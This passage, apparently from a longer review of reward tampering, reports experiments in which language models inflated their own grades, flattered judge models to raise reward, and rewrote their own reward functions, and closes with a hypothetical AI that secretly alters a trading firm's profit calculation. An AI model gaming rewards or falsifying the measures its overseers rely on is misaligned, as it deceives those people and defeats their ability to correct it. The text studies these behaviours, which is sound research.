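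The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure that compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, scored the summaries. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method, REINFORCE, makes outputs more likely when they receive more reward than the recent average.

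The effect was largest for summaries. Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so the link to reward accounts for only about 0.37. The models were already overconfident without that link, though some of the apparent overconfidence may come from ROUGE, because a good summary can use different words from the reference. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade but near zero or negative under Honest, so the link to reward accounts for nearly all of it.

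Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worse for summaries because a model expects less reward from honest work on an ambiguous task. This fits the formula, in which the advantage of manipulation grows as $r_{\text{task}}$ falls. But the formula does not predict that a model's answers will get worse, because once the grade is 1, good and bad answers earn the same reward, just as a cleaning robot with a delusion box earns the same whether or not it sweeps. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks under Selfgrade, while Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting think that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer earns no extra reward when the grade is already 1, so Mistral may have kept an ability that training gave it no reason to lose.

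The models could control the grade but not the external scores, the training algorithm or the code that turned the grade into a reward. They did not need to understand that the grade was the reward, unlike AIXI, which plans ahead, because REINFORCE would reinforce high grades whether or not they understood this. Uesato and colleagues warn against inferring a learner's objective from its feedback alone. In their experiments, removing one statistical correction from a decoupled agent raised its tampering rate from 12% to 19%, although its feedback function stayed the same.

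Language models can also influence graders that they do not directly control. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on training language models to predict how environments respond, describes reward hacking "through self-praise" directed at the model that judged the output. One remedy based part of the reward on fixed rules, which the judge's biases could not affect. Another separated the model's prediction from the rest of its text, which would make praise less likely to reach the judge.

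In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models could change their own reward functions. The researchers trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their reward functions without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but that neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review also notes that such an artificial sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

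### Putting more of the agent in the world

These experiments give some support to the view that learners use a feedback channel within their reach. They cannot test what happens when an agent's memory, evaluation and execution are all part of the world. A REALab agent, for example, can move the blocks, but it cannot forge its record of having moved them, change how it learns from the distance between them, or damage the computer that runs it. The experiments therefore do not test whether a knowledge-seeking agent would forge its own history, or whether an agent would protect its program once it had secured its reward.

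Other platforms put more of the agent inside the world. Kumar and colleagues took ideas from Botworld, which Soares and Fallenstein created in 2014. Botworld's agents are made of the same basic parts as their surroundings, so no sharp boundary separates the two. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, competing programs share one memory and can rewrite each other's code. REALab uses larger building blocks because its designers wanted to train neural networks, and they left embedding more of the agent's computation to future projects.

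Even then, researchers would need a measure of success that the system cannot alter to recognise tampering. They can keep one outside a simulation, but the operator of a real system may have only records that the system can change. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly changes how the firm calculates its profit. The owners could expose the change by selling all the firm's assets and counting the money, but doing so regularly would be expensive, so the firm might lose a great deal before anyone noticed.
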